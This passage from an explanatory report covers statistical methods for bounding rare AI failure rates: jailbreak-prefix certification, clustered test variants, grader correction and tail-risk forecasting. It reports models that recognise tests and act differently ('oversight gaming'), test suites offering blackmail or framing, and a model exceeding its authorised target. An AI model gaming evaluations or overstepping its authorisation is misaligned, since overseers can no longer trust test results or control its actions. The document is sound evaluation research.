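| GPT-4 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 92–100 | 80–96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2 | 74.1 | 92–100 | 60–83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5 | 50.2 | 92–100 | 44–67 |
| Mistral 7B | 100.0 | 41.0 | 92–100 | 22–42 |

The best interval that 50 samples allow is 93–100%, because even if all 50 are unbiased, the lower end is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%. A model that gives biased answers 1% of the time still has a 61% chance of producing 50 unbiased answers. The method is therefore good at exposing frequent bias, as in Mistral 7B, but 50 samples are too few to certify that bias is rare.

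Averaging the intervals also wastes data. The 250 sentences provide 12,500 samples. If every sample were unbiased, pooling them would put the average rate of biased results below about 0.03%, even if the rate varied from sentence to sentence. Averaging the 250 separate intervals would give an upper bound of 7%. If a user needs separate bounds for all 250 sentences to hold at once, the highest possible lower bound on each sentence's rate of unbiased results falls from 93% to 83%.

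Larger samples are practical. Chaudhary and colleagues report that one certificate takes one to two minutes. At that speed, 30,000 samples for a single sentence would take 10 to 20 hours.

### The certificate covers the specified prompts

GPT-4 performed almost perfectly without a prefix and with the unmodified jailbreak, but its certified interval fell to 80–96% with mixed jailbreaks. A near-perfect result on one distribution of prompts therefore did not guarantee a similar result on a closely related one.

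A distribution that looks more hostile isn't always harder for the model, so a user can't certify only the one that seems worst and assume that the model is safer on the others. On the stereotype prompts, Mistral 7B gave unbiased results 73% of the time with the original jailbreak, while its interval for mixed jailbreaks was 85–99%. Vicuna 13B's interval was 71–92% with random tokens and 92–100% with mixed jailbreaks.

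Chaudhary and colleagues describe their results as average-case because the random prefixes may not include the most harmful ones. Many of the responses judged unbiased were refusals to answer, so a model can get a high bound by being unhelpful.

The best remedy is to test on a distribution close to the one that matters, such as a random sample of logged requests. Testers can also specify a distribution over multi-turn conversations, as in work from 2026, mentioned in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, that bounds the probability of a catastrophic reply. *BEAVER* (2025) computes bounds that hold with certainty on a model's risk for each prompt, without sampling replies, and uses a Clopper–Pearson interval only for the share of prompts that it classes as risky.

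### Variants of the same test

A team that needs 30,000 tests may write 3,000 scenarios and have a program produce ten variants of each. If the variants of a scenario always pass or fail together, the team has only 3,000 independent results, and the bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures is 0.1% instead of 0.01%.

The usual correction for clustered questions doesn't help when a sample contains no failures. As Bowyer and colleagues describe it, the correction adds up the products of deviations from the average score for pairs of questions in the same cluster. Without failures, every deviation is zero, so the correction is zero too. In their simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that estimates how similar the questions in a cluster are had the right coverage at every sample size. But a sample without failures contains almost no information about that similarity,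 so the result depends heavily on the prior.

A safer method is to count a scenario as failed if the model fails any of its variants, and apply the exact bound to the number of failed scenarios. This requires only that the scenarios be independent. The bound also holds for the failure rate per test, because that rate is never higher than the rate per scenario. Writing more scenarios, rather than more variants, then improves the bound.

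The test cases in real evaluations can be far from independent. Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), describes a suite that gave the model opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. Even if those three were a random sample of dangerous situations, passing all of them would give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

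In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use regression models to estimate how difficult each benchmark question is and to separate the sources of variation in the results. NIST warns in its summary that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty.

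### Bounds after a clean sample

When a sample contains no failures, Student's t bound is zero, as in the earlier example with 100 tests. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that the bootstrap has the same fault. Intervals based on a normal approximation can extend below 0% or above 100%, as Bowyer and colleagues show with a tool-use benchmark of 20 questions. With 3 failures in 20, for instance, the standard 95% interval is 15% plus or minus 15.6 points, so it starts below zero.

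The table shows how many clean tests each bound needs to certify 1 in 10,000 at δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Student's t | any number (the bound is always 0%) |
| Clopper–Pearson | 30,000 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 30,000 |
| Maurer–Pontil | 86,000 |
| Hoeffding | 150 million |

The Bayesian and exact (Clopper–Pearson) bounds are nearly identical here, so the usual complaint that Clopper–Pearson is too wide doesn't apply. After a sample with no failures, the Wilson interval, an approximation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, has an upper bound of about 2.7/n instead of 3/n. That is slightly too low for a certificate, because the bound can fail 6.7% of the time when its nominal error rate is 5%.

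### Correcting an automatic grader

People can't easily read 30,000 replies, so another language model usually grades them. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of AI measurement institutes, describes such automated evaluations as increasingly central. But graders make mistakes, and without a correction the bound applies to the rate of failures the grader reports rather than the true failure rate. For example, the bias detector that Chaudhary and colleagues used on BOLD matched people's judgments in 76% of cases.

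Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the score using a subsample that people have also labelled. Let s be the share of harmful replies that the grader flags, and f the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. If a proportion θ of replies is truly harmful, the grader flags

q = s · θ + f · (1 − θ)

of them. Solving for θ gives

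θ = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the grader flags 300 of 10,000 replies, or 3%. In the human-labelled sample, it flags 180 of 200 harmful replies and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, so s is 90% and f is 2%. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%, which means most of the 300 flags were false alarms.

Even with a sample of 10,000, the corrected rate is very uncertain. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of 0% to 2.1%. About 87% of the variance comes from the 1,000 harmless replies used to estimate f, so labelling more harmless replies would narrow the interval, but grading more replies automatically would hardly help. Their paper also gives a procedure for deciding, from a small pilot sample, which kind of reply people should label next.

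Their interval relies on a normal approximation. To certify a bound on θ, a developer can instead compute one-sided Clopper–Pearson bounds on q, s and f, each with failure probability δ/3, and take the largest θ they allow. In the example, this gives an upper bound of 2.7%.

Subtracting false alarms stops working when failures are very rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a grader that wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms for every real failure. The team would have to know the false-alarm rate f to within a small fraction of 0.1%, which takes a huge number of labels. Having people check every flagged reply is easier. They would check about 30 replies in 30,000 tests, and only the grader's misses would remain as a source of error. If the checks confirm no failures, and the grader caught 180 of 200 harmful replies as before, the upper bound is about 1 in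 6,900 instead of 1 in 10,000.

This assumes that the grader catches the tested model's harmful replies as often as it caught the 200 in the sample. A model that rarely fails provides few examples, so the 200 will usually come from other models or from deliberate attacks, and may be easier to recognise than the tested model's own. The people who check replies also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that treating their labels as the truth distorts the estimates of s and f. The distortion can be corrected if the human error rates are known and, for a given reply, human mistakes are independent of the grader's.

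### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

A yes/no result uses little of the information available from a model. Two prompts may both produce a safe reply when tested, even though one would produce a harmful reply once in a million attempts and the other once in a hundred. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's chance of producing a harmful reply its elicitation probability.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure by sampling the model directly takes many samples, but importance sampling can reduce the number needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful replies, samples from the steered version and reweights the results to estimate the original model's rate. If the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million attempts and the steered one once in ten, 1,000 steered samples contain about 100 harmful replies.

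Studying each sampled prompt more carefully makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. If 1 prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful reply, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing every such prompt. A tighter bound from the same sample requires an assumption about the unsampled prompts.

Jones and colleagues assume that the highest elicitation probabilities follow a regular pattern. They convert each probability p into a score,

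ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls in a straight line as ψ rises. This is a property of the Gumbel distribution, which often describes the largest values in big samples. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor.

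In the next table, an invented test supplies the first two rows and the assumption supplies the rest.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

The main experiments used prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single calculation per prompt.

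When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

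The forecast was below the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and a valid 95% upper bound would fall below the true value at most 5% of the time. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

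A forecast above the limit is therefore a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast below it doesn't certify that the model will stay within the limit, because it depends on the straight line continuing far beyond the data. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts, much less than the step from a test set to billions of queries. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that users don't adapt to the model's answers.

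### Models that recognise a test

Every bound in this section assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in them, but fails once in 1,000 times when it takes a situation to be real. In 30,000 tests, it would take only 300 to be real, so it would have a 74% chance of passing every test. If it did, the team would certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate in use. Most additional tests of the same kind would not measure how the model behaves in use.

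Recent models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and that it did not always put this into words. In another system card from that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being evaluated.

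OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. It also defines "oversight gaming" as a model acting on its reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored, in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI writes elsewhere that if a model behaves well mainly because of what it believes a test rewards, it is unclear how that behaviour carries over to deployment.

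Discarding tests in which the model's output mentions being tested only partly solves the problem, because it keeps the tests that the model detected without mentioning them. Anthropic did not trust the remaining results for Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason.

Tests are better when models find them harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment from the UK AI Security Institute. None of the models tested could reliably distinguish its records from those of real deployment. The study still lists evaluation awareness and the narrow range of scenarios as limitations.

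Developers can also build tests from real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test of 54,000 independent tasks with no failures would certify a failure rate of at most about 1 in 18,000.

Users who search for failures also violate this assumption, because they keep changing their prompts until one works, and no random sample of prompts represents that search. Even without such a search, 10,000 independent random attempts at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. OpenAI's system card reports a more direct test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers and the model gets credit only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts.

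### Bounds in developers' reports

OpenAI's card gives 95% confidence intervals for how often GPT-6 Astra refuses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Other AI models wrote these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI cautions in the card that the earlier models' results on the prompts don't represent real traffic. The intervals therefore measure sampling error on deliberately hard prompts and do not bound the failure rate in use. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

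Summaries for the public often leave out the uncertainty. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is large for any reasonable number of runs, but the upper bound on GPT-6 Astra's failure rate depends on how many there were. With no failures, the 95% upper bound is 5.8% after 50 independent runs and 0.3% after 1,000.
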